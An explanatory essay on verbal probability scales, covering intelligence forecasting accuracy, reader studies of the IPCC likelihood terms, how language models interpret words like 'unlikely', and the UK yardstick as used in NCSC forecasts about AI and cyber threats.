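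The analysts were also underconfident, especially on hard and important questions. Their probabilities typically differed by about 13 percentage points from the rates at which events occurred. Mandel and Barnes could cut this gap to about 5 points by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by reading 75% as 90%. Their correction also turned 90% into certainty and 10% into zero. This improved these forecasts on average, but a government that read every 10% warning of a catastrophe as zero would be unprepared when one occurred. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before adopting the correction.

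The score leaves out the vaguest forecasts. About 16% had no numerical probability because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", and about 20% of those with a numerical probability had no clear outcome. When Mandel and Barnes assigned the "could" and "might" forecasts a probability of 50%, the average score worsened to 0.097, which is still good.

A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used probability words that could be turned into numbers. It again found very good calibration and some underconfidence. It found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the result. An easy question might be whether a country will start a war in the next six months, since many countries do not.

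Forecasts are much harder to score when analysts give no numbers. In one comparison of US intelligence reports with an internal prediction market, readers had to work out what probabilities the reports implied. A commentary on it, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, points out that the readers' answers closely tracked their own personal forecasts, so the comparison may have measured the readers' accuracy instead of the reports'.

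### What rounding to words costs

The Canadian results show that analysts can forecast well with nine numbers, but not whether finer numbers would be better or seven words would be worse. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The data cover 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

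The volunteers gave percentages. Friedman and colleagues moved each percentage to the middle of the band it fell in and calculated how much worse the Brier score became. They tried the seven bands of Directive 203, three equal bands to stand for low, moderate and high confidence, and two bands to stand for phrases like "we assess", which convey only that something is probably true. The last three columns give the average increase in the score:

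| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Seven bands (Directive 203) | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year. Their average percentage losses are so large partly because they scored almost zero on some questions, and even a small increase from near zero is a large percentage. Their median loss was 1.7% with the directive's bands and 142% with two bands.

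The directive's words reduce accuracy very little for most people. The loss falls mainly on the best forecasters and depends heavily on the bands at the ends of the scale. When Friedman and colleagues used seven equal bands, like those in the Council's box, the superforecasters' average loss rose from 6.1% to 40.4%. The lowest equal band runs from 0 to 14%, so a forecast of 1% becomes 7%, compared with 3% in the directive's lowest band.

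A small example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose an analyst gives one event a 62% chance and another a 78% chance, and both figures are exactly right. Under the directive both events are "likely", which covers 55–80%, and a reader who takes the middle of the range will assume 67.5% for each. The expected Brier scores are:

| True probability | Score if the reader gets the number | Score if the reader assumes 67.5% | Loss |
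|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.2356 | 0.2386 | 0.0030 |
| 78% | 0.1716 | 0.1826 | 0.0110 |
| Average | 0.2036 | 0.2106 | 0.0070 |

The average score gets about 3.5% worse. That is a small loss, but a commander who would act only on a chance above 70% should act in the second case and hold back in the first. The commander can't distinguish the two cases if both are described as "likely".

Friedman and colleagues did not ask anyone to forecast in words. They also assumed that every reader takes a word to mean the middle of its official band. This assumption makes the words look more precise than they are, since Heuer's NATO officers read them so differently.

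### The argument over words and numbers

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a force of Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. Their report to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success". General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought people would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable, and the Bay of Pigs invasion went ahead. Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures.

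People who prefer words worry most about false precision. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from greater conviction. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that a subjective probability is meant to express conviction, and that stating it as a number doesn't turn it into a measurement. The tournament results partly support each side. Superforecasters could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, more than the seven on the scale. But on the average question, the forecasters as a group reliably benefited from only about six levels. These are cautious estimates, but they give little support for reporting 62% instead of 60%.

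A second worry is that readers may treat a number as more scientific than it is. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that this happens, but they would describe the weakness of the evidence separately, because a vague word does not remove the problem. If a reader has no reason to favour any part of a range, "between 40% and 80%" leads to the same decision as "60%". This argument applies only to the probability of a single event, and they would not want analysts to reduce a range of possible death tolls to one figure.

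Analysts who use words instead of numbers can also be accused of false precision if they add a confidence rating. Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*, quote a policy expert who sees false precision in most confidence ratings that rest on one analyst's opinion. They also ask what an organisation should conclude from two medium-confidence warnings about the same cyberattack. The organisation might become more confident because the warnings agree, or less confident because neither source was willing to say "high". Numerical probabilities would not show whether the two sources were independent, but there are at least rules for combining probabilities.

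Many analysts dislike giving numbers. The contributor to The Cipher Brief thinks plain words are more effective, and adds that much of the best work happens in a quick email or phone call, where a seven-point scale gets in the way. Friedman and colleagues found that education and numeracy did not predict who benefited from precision after allowing for forecasting skill, which counts against an excuse some of Kent's "poets" might have given, that they had no head for figures. Practice, teamwork and about an hour of training in probability did predict who benefited.

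Analysts may also prefer vague words because vague forecasts are hard to prove wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this a semantic trick, since a reader can always take the middle of the range and judge the analyst by it. The trick often works, as the difficulty of scoring the US reports shows. The Canadian analysts found a reasonable compromise by keeping numbers for scoring and giving their readers words. Printing the number beside the word, as Heuer recommended, would also have protected those readers from Kennedy's mistake.

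### Rare harms and distant deadlines

The tournament forecasts looked ahead 76 days on average, and the Canadian ones at most about a year. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for the shorter and longer forecasts in their data, but none of those forecasts ran for many years. Their questions also had to be precise enough for a judge to settle. A fifth of the Canadian forecasts had outcomes that nobody could agree on, and a question like "Will humans lose control of AI?" would probably have had the same problem.

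Even a long record may not help much in judging forecasts of rare events. Fifty years without an AI catastrophe would favour an expert who put the annual risk at 0.1% over one who put it at 1% by only about 1.6 to 1.

The Brier score is also a poor measure of how much rounding matters when the harm is rare. If the true chance is 0.1% and a reader assumes 3%, the middle of the directive's lowest band, the expected score worsens by less than 0.001. That is a thirteenth of the loss from reading 78% as 67.5%, yet the reader has overestimated the risk thirtyfold. A government that used the 3% figure to weigh the cost of a safeguard against the expected number of deaths would overestimate those deaths by the same factor. Friedman and Zeckhauser similarly complain that "remote" could mean one in ten or one in a million.

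Superforecasters lost the most accuracy when rounding changed their most extreme forecasts, so a scale for AI catastrophes probably needs several terms below 5%. But the superforecasters had learned the outcomes of many earlier questions. An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% has had no such feedback on catastrophes, and may not be able to tell 0.1% from 1%.

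## The climate panel's likelihood scale and how readers understand it

Friedman and colleagues measured the loss from rounding probabilities to words by assuming that every reader takes a word to mean the middle of its official band. Psychologists have tested that assumption most thoroughly on IPCC reports. Most readers they tested took "very likely" to mean a probability well below the 90% that the IPCC intends, and giving them a table of definitions did little to correct this.

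### How a finding gets its likelihood word

Mastrandrea and colleagues ask IPCC authors to assess the evidence before using the likelihood scale. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and then rate its agreement as low, medium or high. If these ratings are good enough, they can state a level of confidence. They should use a likelihood word only if they can also determine a probability and their confidence is high or very high. A likelihood word with no confidence level beside it therefore implies high confidence.

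Suppose the panel's authors are assessing how rainfall will change in some region. If they don't know whether it will rise or fall, they describe the evidence and explain what the answer depends on. If they know the direction but not the size of the change, they can usually add a confidence level. If they can give a range, they can often attach a probability to it. If they know enough for a full probability distribution, they should publish it, including the extreme values, because an improbable change can still matter a great deal if it is large or irreversible.

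The probability can come from statistics, climate models or expert opinion. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an estimate before the group discussion, since groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Kent's Board did not do this in 1951, and its members learned only afterwards how much their estimates differed.

*Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) points out that the IPCC calculates some likelihoods with Bayesian statistics and others with frequentist statistics, so the same word can stand for different kinds of number. Bayesian methods give the probability of a hypothesis in light of the evidence, while frequentist methods measure how often a procedure would go wrong if scientists repeated it many times. Dethier concludes that the words express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis,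 according to some method. If so, a reader who treats "very likely" as betting odds of nine to one is assuming more than the IPCC has calculated.

### Ranges that sit inside one another

The IPCC's ranges nest inside one another, unlike the bands of the intelligence scales. "Likely" (66–100%) contains "very likely" (90–100%), which contains "virtually certain" (99–100%). Authors can also use a few extra terms, such as "extremely likely" (95–100%) and "more likely than not" (above 50%). An event with a 97% chance fits four of these terms, but on the American scale it fits only "almost certain" and its synonym.

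The IPCC's nested ranges suit authors who know only a lower limit. If the evidence shows that a probability is at least 66% but doesn't rule out 95%, they can correctly call the outcome "likely". An American analyst who used the same word would also be saying that the probability is no higher than 80%.

The disadvantage is that readers may not realise the ranges nest. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, note that a reader of the table could take "likely" to mean either 67–90% or 67–100%. The first reading is reasonable because the IPCC asks its authors to choose the most informative wording, so an author who could support "very likely" should have used it.

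### The Illinois experiment

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, including a prediction that heatwaves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC had in mind, and the lowest and highest it could have meant.

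One group had no guidance, and a second could click to open the IPCC's likelihood scale at any time. A third saw the IPCC's range beside the probability word in every sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range there, usually five or ten percentage points wide. The table compares the median best estimates of the first two groups with those of the last two.

| Word | IPCC range | Median, word only | Median, word and range |
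|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the volunteers saw only the word, their median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and a quarter of them read "very likely" as less than 70%. Printing the range as well moved all four medians away from 50% and reduced the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%.

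Giving volunteers the table helped much less. For the four words above, 13.5% of the volunteers' ranges fell entirely within the IPCC's when they had the table, compared with 6.1% when they had no guide to the words' meanings.

Double negatives in the test sentences may have contributed to the poor results for the low words, but they probably explain little of the problem. Budescu and colleagues had rewritten some sentences to get enough examples of "unlikely", which produced wording such as "unlikely" that there "has not been" significant warming. A volunteer who lost track of the negatives would have given a high number. But sentences with the same word generally got similar answers, with or without a double negative.

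The volunteers also gave narrower ranges when the printed range was narrower. Those who saw the IPCC's full range for "very likely" typically gave ranges 23 points wide, and those who saw the narrower one gave ranges 11 points wide. An author who has better evidence than the standard range implies can therefore show this by printing a narrower range.

### Readers in 24 countries

Budescu and other researchers later repeated the test with almost 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the results. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, two for each probability word. One group saw the sentences as the IPCC prints them, with the table available, and the other saw the numerical range beside each word. The figures below are the percentages of participants' best estimates that fell within the IPCC's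 range.

| Word | Table available | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Average | 27% | 40% |

In every country, readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%, while the middle of the IPCC's range is 95%.

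Some of this shift would occur even if readers made only random errors. An estimate of a 95% probability can be far too low but at most five points too high, so random errors pull the average down. They affect a median less, though, and the Illinois median for "very unlikely" was still 33%.

Printing the range roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the two extreme words. It also made readings more alike across languages. Even then, three estimates in five were outside the range the reader had just seen. One possible reason is motivated reasoning, since people's readings in these studies were related to their politics and their beliefs about climate change. Another is that the printed ranges gave only one limit, as in "greater than 90%". Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers came closer to the intended meaning when they saw "0–33%" than "< 33%".

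Budescu presented the results at an IPCC meeting in Oslo in 2016. He asked the IPCC to print the numerical range every time it used a likelihood word, to stop the ranges from overlapping, and to move their limits closer to how people naturally understand the words. The next chance to change the scale is the seventh assessment report. The IPCC (2026) announced that experts could review the first draft of the report's physical science volume from August to October 2026.

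### Table, pop-up or brackets

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the American scale, whose bands do not overlap. Their 924 volunteers, just over half of them Australian, read eight sentences from US intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest figure for each. One group saw only the words. A second could open a table of the ranges through a link, a third could see the range in a pop-up by hovering over the word, and a fourth read it in brackets in the sentence.

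The main measure was how much a volunteer's range overlapped with the official one. Suppose a volunteer gives 1–15% for "very unlikely", which officially means 5–20%. The two ranges share 10 points (5–15%) and together span 19 points (1–20%), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

| What the volunteer saw | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
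| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up range | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The table and the pop-up helped little, mainly because many people didn't use them. Only 47% of the volunteers with the link clicked on it, and those who did typically opened the table for two of the eight sentences. Only 46% of those with the pop-up said they had used it, although the instructions mentioned it. But even the volunteers who opened the table at least once averaged an overlap of only 44%, far less than those who saw brackets.

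Other readers have ignored tables too. In the 24-country study, participants opened the table about one time in eight. An earlier study by Budescu's group found that 19% of best estimates fell within the IPCC's ranges when readers had a table, 21% when they had no guide to the ranges, and 30% when the text included the range.

Readers agreed with the American scale far more often than with the IPCC's, even when they saw only the words. The position of the bands probably explains part of the difference. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review that pooled medical studies, found that people take "very likely" to mean 84% on average, which is inside the American band of 80–95% but below the IPCC's minimum of 90%. The volunteers may also have been unusually keen, since all had signed up to hear about a research project.

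Wintle and colleagues' volunteers put the American scale's "likely" at 73% on average and its "unlikely" at 29%, both further from 50% than the midpoints of the official bands (67.5% and 32.5%). For the words at the two ends of the scale, their estimates were instead too close to 50%, as were those of the IPCC's readers.

### What else changes the reading

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that each person tends to use probability words consistently, but that people differ in what they mean by them. One person may always use "likely" for anything above 50%, and another only for 75% or more. People may also rank the words differently. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, asked 110 psychology students in London to put a number on each of the IPCC's seven terms. Only two students gave seven numbers that all fell within the IPCC's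 ranges, and only 37% ranked the terms as the IPCC does. In a later test in Hyde Park, the researchers overheard a woman say she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

**Context and base rates.** How people read a probability word also depends on the sentence around it. The Illinois volunteers gave "likely" a higher figure in a sentence about the most extreme hot nights than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suspect that the vagueness of "most extreme" caused this, although the two events differ in other ways too. Harris and colleagues cite experiments showing that people's readings also depend on the base rate, meaning how often such an event happens. For example, "a good chance of snow" may suggest a higher number in Oslo than in Rome. Training does not seem to prevent this. Wintle and colleagues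 describe a study of weather forecasters who had learned fixed numbers for their phrases, but whose interpretations still varied with context as much as other people's.

In other experiments cited by Harris and colleagues, people gave the same phrase a higher probability when it described a very bad outcome than when it described a more neutral one. This suggests that readers would take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about human extinction than in one about a software fault. But writers may also adjust their words to the severity of the outcome. Patt and Schrag, whose experiment Budescu and colleagues cite, found that severity affects how people interpret the words, and that writers and readers interpret them differently. They suspected that the public would underestimate the IPCC's probabilities. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors that readers may adjust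 for severity, but the scale does not correct for this.

**Positive and negative phrasing.** Two phrases can mean the same probability and still lead to different decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were told either that there was "some possibility" that a medical treatment would help or that its effect was "quite uncertain". Almost three times as many endorsed the treatment after the first phrase, although a control group had given the two phrases the same probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore suggest stating the probability of both outcomes, for example a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving.

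Negative words also produce more disagreement. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of the best estimates (a measure of their spread) was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This may be partly because some people take "unlikely" to mean that an event will not happen at all. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people took an "improbable" exam grade to be one that no student had received, rather than one that a few had. Most AI risk assessments need these negative words because the catastrophes they discuss usually fall in the low half of the scale.

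The IPCC publishes its reports in six languages. Harris and colleagues found that the Chinese version of the 2007 report translated "unlikely" with a word that literally means "impossible". Of 84 Chinese students, 51% gave that word a probability of zero. Even with a better translation, the Chinese students read the scale differently from British students. The Chinese students' median estimate was 50% for "likely" and 70% for "very likely", and only 6% ranked the seven terms in the IPCC's order. A test with 105 people in a park in Jinan gave the same two medians. A Chinese reader could therefore take "likely" to mean that scientists have no idea either way.

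### Scales built from readers' own usage

If readers won't learn the official meanings of probability words, an institution could adopt the meanings readers already use. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built two such scales from the answers of about 340 Americans in the international study, who had given a lowest, best and highest figure for each of the four words shown on its own.

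The peak value method uses only the best estimates. It plots how many people gave each number for each word, and sets the boundary between two neighbouring words where their curves cross. The membership function method also uses the lowest and highest figures. If someone's lowest figure for "unlikely" is 10%, their best estimate 25% and their highest figure 40%, then 25% gets a score of 1 for that word, 10% and 40% get 0, and 17.5%, halfway between 10% and 25%, gets 0.5. The method averages these scores across people and assigns each number to the word with the highest average.

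| Word | IPCC | Peak value | Membership function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

Ho and colleagues then checked how well each scale matched the answers of British and Australian participants who had read the IPCC's sentences. Although the participants had access to the IPCC's table, about a quarter of their answers fell within its ranges, compared with 40–50% for the new scales.

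But the new ranges would be awkward to use. "Likely" starts below 50% on both scales, so a writer could call something "likely" when it will probably not happen. This is partly because Ho and colleagues divided the full range from 0 to 100% among only four terms, with none for an even chance. "Very unlikely" extends to 15%, so it would not distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 0.1% risk. The new ranges also matched readers' interpretations better partly because the range for "very likely" became at least twice as wide.

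Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each probability, in steps of ten percentage points, fitted each of eight phrases. They checked the resulting scales against the answers of 27 British analysts, and these scales also matched the analysts' understanding better than the official American and British ones did. But when Wintle and colleagues applied the same two methods to more than 800 members of the public, they got scales fairly close to the official American one. An institution would therefore have to decide whose usage to follow, and the Chinese results suggest that it might need a different scale for each language.

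Wintle and colleagues add that people may not know how they themselves use these words. They also think institutions that often deal with rare events may need to reserve some words for very narrow ranges, such as 0–1%, even though ordinary readers do not use any word that narrowly.

### How language models read the words

People increasingly read probability words written by language models, which also summarise reports that contain them. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared how two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 123 surveyed people interpreted 17 such expressions. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from the people on 11 of them and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median matched the human median for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but was 15 points off for "likely" and 10 points off for "unlikely". GPT-4 was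 generally further from the human answers than GPT-3.5, although it was the more capable model.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) ran a larger test in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. They gave 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", to 19 models from six developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The expressions were not placed in sentences. Each model gave each expression a number from 0 to 100 ten times, then ten more times with a short explanation. For the human figures, Petridis and colleagues used a 1990 analysis by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz, which pooled 20 studies of how people interpret 52 expressions.

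On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give higher numbers for the other words. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The human average is misleading, because Mosteller and Youtz found that people split into two groups, one reading "possible" as close to zero and the other as close to 50%, so few people would choose 37%. This split supports Kent's view that the word should be left without odds.

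Comparing pairs of opposites gives the size of the shift for other words. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their numbers would add up to 100.

| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely + likely | 85 | 95.7 |
| Improbable + probable | 84 | 91.3 |
| Very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 95.7 |

The models' figures for "unlikely" and "likely" are together about 11 points higher than people's, or roughly 5 points per word. People differ from each other by more than this, with a standard deviation of 13 to 21 points in Wintle and colleagues' experiment. A reader is therefore more likely to misunderstand a model's "unlikely" because of how that reader usually interprets the word than because of the average gap between models and people.

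In their abstract, Petridis and colleagues emphasise an upward bias for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but the models gave higher numbers for positive words too. The extra shift for negative words was about 2 points and borderline significant, and it was no longer significant when the models had to explain their answers. If the bias is real, a patient who reads a chatbot's statement that side effects are "unlikely" will tend to infer a slightly lower risk than the model would give for that word.

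Asking for an explanation usually made each model's answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. It also caused some strange errors. One small model gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how likely the prompt's text was to occur in ordinary writing.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether the models used the words consistently. They gave a model a number and asked for a word to describe it, then asked the same model in a separate query what number the word stood for. If a model described 43% as "about even" and then gave 50% for "about even", its error was 7 points. Answering 50% every time would produce an average error of 25 points. GPT-5.5 averaged 4.5 points, but four of the smaller models, including GPT-5.4 nano, averaged more than 25.

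In a 2024 study by Belem and colleagues, which Petridis and colleagues describe, language models gave the same expression a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they classified as true than to one they classified as false. People did this too, but much less. When a model turns an expert's "likely" into a number, the result may therefore depend partly on whether the model classifies the expert's claim as true.

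All these tests measure how a model interprets the words, not how accurate its forecasts are. The human figures come from studies more than 35 years old, and Petridis and colleagues used only one wording for each prompt. Printing a range would avoid most of the problem, because the word's meaning would then be explicit for both the model and its reader.

### Printing the range beside the word

A writer who uses a probability word should print its range beside it every time. This worked better than a separate table when tested in Illinois and across 24 countries, and it did so with both the IPCC's scale and the American one. A table at the front of a report still helps writers stay consistent, but many readers will never look at it.

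The range should have two limits, as in "0–33%", and be as narrow as the evidence allows. Budescu and colleagues give the example of two "likely" findings, one at 66–85% and the other at 80–90%. A narrow range matters even more at the bottom of the scale. The expert in the invented example who put loss of control over AI at 0.6% could correctly write "unlikely (0–33%)" under the IPCC's rules, but "exceptionally unlikely (0.3–1%)" would be far more informative. Readers in these experiments never saw a range wholly below 1%, so the results do not show how well they would understand one.

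For negative words such as "unlikely", it may be better to put the number first. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment that compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word came first or stood alone, people tended to think of outcomes at or beyond the end of the possible range. When they saw only the number, they no longer did this, but most of their answers were still too low. When the number came before the word, the answers were spread fairly evenly above and below the correct one.

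That result also supports keeping the word alongside the number. *Words or numbers?* argues that intelligence agencies should reconsider their reliance on words, because training can reduce the drawbacks of numbers but not those of words. But many readers prefer words, and printing both adds little more than a few characters.

Attaching a numerical range to a probability word doesn't make a forecast clear if the event is vaguely defined. The IPCC called a "large abrupt transition" in the Atlantic's overturning circulation this century "very unlikely". Readers could agree on the probability and still disagree about what counts as large or abrupt.

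Writers may object to so many numbers at first. The Canadian analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes scored objected because they feared readers would think someone had calculated the figures scientifically. According to Barnes, whose account Wintle and colleagues cite, the analysts got used to the numbers, which made people pay more attention to the judgements.

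## The UK probability yardstick applied to AI threats

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, uses the UK's probability yardstick to forecast how AI will affect cyberattacks. It published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025, so some of the forecasts can now be checked. In August 2026, three researchers used the same yardstick to rate claims about small wars and AI catastrophes, a very different use from the one its designers intended.

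### Seven terms and six gaps

Defence Intelligence, which serves the Ministry of Defence, developed the yardstick in the early 2000s, and analysts across the UK government now use an updated form (Defence Intelligence, 2023). The designers drew on academic research and tried to match each term to an average reader's understanding of it. They left gaps between the ranges because they thought a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy.

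The six gaps between the yardstick's terms are each about five percentage points wide, so nearly a third of the scale has no term. An analyst who puts an event at 77% has to choose between "likely" (about 55–75%) and "highly likely" (about 80–90%), but the choice matters little because the limits are only approximate. The gap at 50% is a bigger problem, because an analyst who thinks an attack is as likely as not has to choose between "realistic possibility" (about 40% to below 50%) and "likely".

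"Likely" also covers a range twice as wide as the terms on either side of it. An attack with a 30% chance is "unlikely" and one with a 45% chance is a "realistic possibility", but in both cases it is "likely" that there will be no attack, at 70% and 55% respectively.

Kent's rule against modifying "possible" would have excluded "realistic possibility". The UK uses the phrase but publishes a range for it. NCSC prints the yardstick near the top of both assessments under the heading "How likely is a 'realistic possibility'?", presumably because it expects readers to be unsure. In *Probability phrases*, Minton found that most people put the phrase at around 60%, above the official range, while a sizeable minority took it as a caveat and put it under 30%, below the range. Minton's analysis is on a personal website and is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what Wark found for "serious possibility".

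Intelligence analysts don't always follow official probability scales. Dhami (2018) found that they used a wide variety of wording but left out some of the phrases in the official lists. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts who use other probability wording should explain what it means, and they may flag any assumption that a whole judgement depends on. The UK government also warns analysts against sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgements but leave the reader to guess how likely Y is.

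### What NCSC forecast

NCSC's analysts combine classified intelligence with academic work, open sources and what they learn from industry. They do not explain how this material led them to a particular term. Neither assessment gives a rating of analytic confidence, although the government's guidance presents these ratings alongside the yardstick.

The table lists the main judgements and some of the more specific ones.

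| Year | Judgement | Term | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over two years | Almost certain (95%+) | Partly: attacks can be counted, but AI's contribution is hard to separate |
| 2024 | Attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely (25–35%) | Only with a definition of "more advanced" |
| 2024 | AI will contribute to the global ransomware threat | Likely (55–75%) | No: any contribution would count |
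| 2024 | Capable criminal groups will sell AI-enabled tools | Almost certain (95%+) | Yes |
| 2024 | Highly capable states have enough malware to train a model to evade detection | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | Only with secret intelligence |
| 2025 | AI will make parts of cyber intrusion "more effective and efficient" | Almost certain (95%+) | No: too vague |
| 2025 | AI will shorten the time between disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation | Almost certain (95%+) | Yes, with a consistent measure |
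| 2025 | AI will mainly enhance existing methods of attack, not create new ones, to 2027 | Highly likely (80–90%) | Partly |
| 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will be developed by 2027 | Unlikely (25–35%) | Yes, with a definition of "advanced" |
| 2025 | Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance (up to 5%) | Yes |
| 2025 | Critical systems will become "more vulnerable" to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | No: vague, and it holds only under an assumption |

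The vaguest judgements tend to get the strongest terms. The key judgements of the 2025 assessment contain seven terms from the yardstick, and five of them are "almost certainly". One judgement is that insufficient cyber security will almost certainly give attackers more opportunity to misuse AI. This is almost true by definition, because security that gave them no such opportunity would be sufficient. An agency that mostly made forecasts like this would get an excellent Brier score, but its forecasts would give readers little information.

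The specific judgements are more useful. NCSC gives universal access to defensive AI a "remote chance" and says it is "almost certain" that some systems will fall behind. These judgements are consistent because the two outcomes are roughly opposites, and NCSC makes this link explicit. NCSC is less consistent about full automation. It calls this "unlikely", which leaves a chance of about 30%, but then says skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", which most of Wark's respondents would have read as a chance of at least 90%.

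Two stated assumptions make the forecasts harder to score. The whole 2024 assessment assumes no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, which NCSC defines as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society. People could disagree about whether such a breakthrough has happened, and anyone who thinks it has could excuse every wrong forecast in the document. The 2025 judgement on critical systems assumes "a lag, or no change" in defences. If defenders kept up, the forecast was never tested, and if only some did, as NCSC expects, it is unclear whether the assumption held.

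That judgement is also hard to reconcile with another. NCSC says that faster exploitation of known flaws will "highly likely" contribute to an increased threat to critical infrastructure, yet it gives less than an even chance that critical systems will become more vulnerable, even if nobody improves the defences. The two judgements may not conflict, because the second concerns advanced attackers who use flaws that nobody has fixed. But a grid operator who read just the key judgements would see only the lower probability.

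### Checking the forecasts against 2026

**Fully automated attacks.** KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that in December 2026 two AI models solved the hardest hacking range (a practice network) that the UK's AI Security Institute has built. The range had no planted flaw for the models to find. NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Earlier that year, agents in OpenAI's tests had compromised parts of two real companies' systems, though no hostile group was directing them.

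Whether the "unlikely" event has happened depends on what NCSC meant by the "development" of such attacks. If it meant that the capability would exist, these results suggest that it now does, or very nearly does. If it meant that a hostile group would carry out an advanced attack with no human involved, neither case counts. "To 2027" could also mean until the start of that year or until its end. Taking "unlikely" as 30%, the forecast scores 0.49 if the event happened and 0.09 if it did not. Even a score of 0.49, the worse of the two, would not show that NCSC was wrong to say "unlikely".

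**Existing methods.** This forecast looks better. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that from September 2025 to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting public-facing applications or remote services, sending phishing messages, or misusing valid accounts. But these methods were common before attackers had AI, so somebody who ignored AI could have made the same forecast. The figure also does not show how many of the attackers used AI to make these methods work better, which is the other half of the judgement.

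In the same twelve months, NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. One year's total cannot show an increase, and the number of reports depends partly on how willing victims are to come forward. Computer Weekly reports 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations between January and May 2026. That is 40 a month, compared with 28 a month for the cases NCSC supported, which cover every kind of victim. Either incidents were concentrated in those five months or the two counts use different definitions, so combining them would not give a reliable trend.

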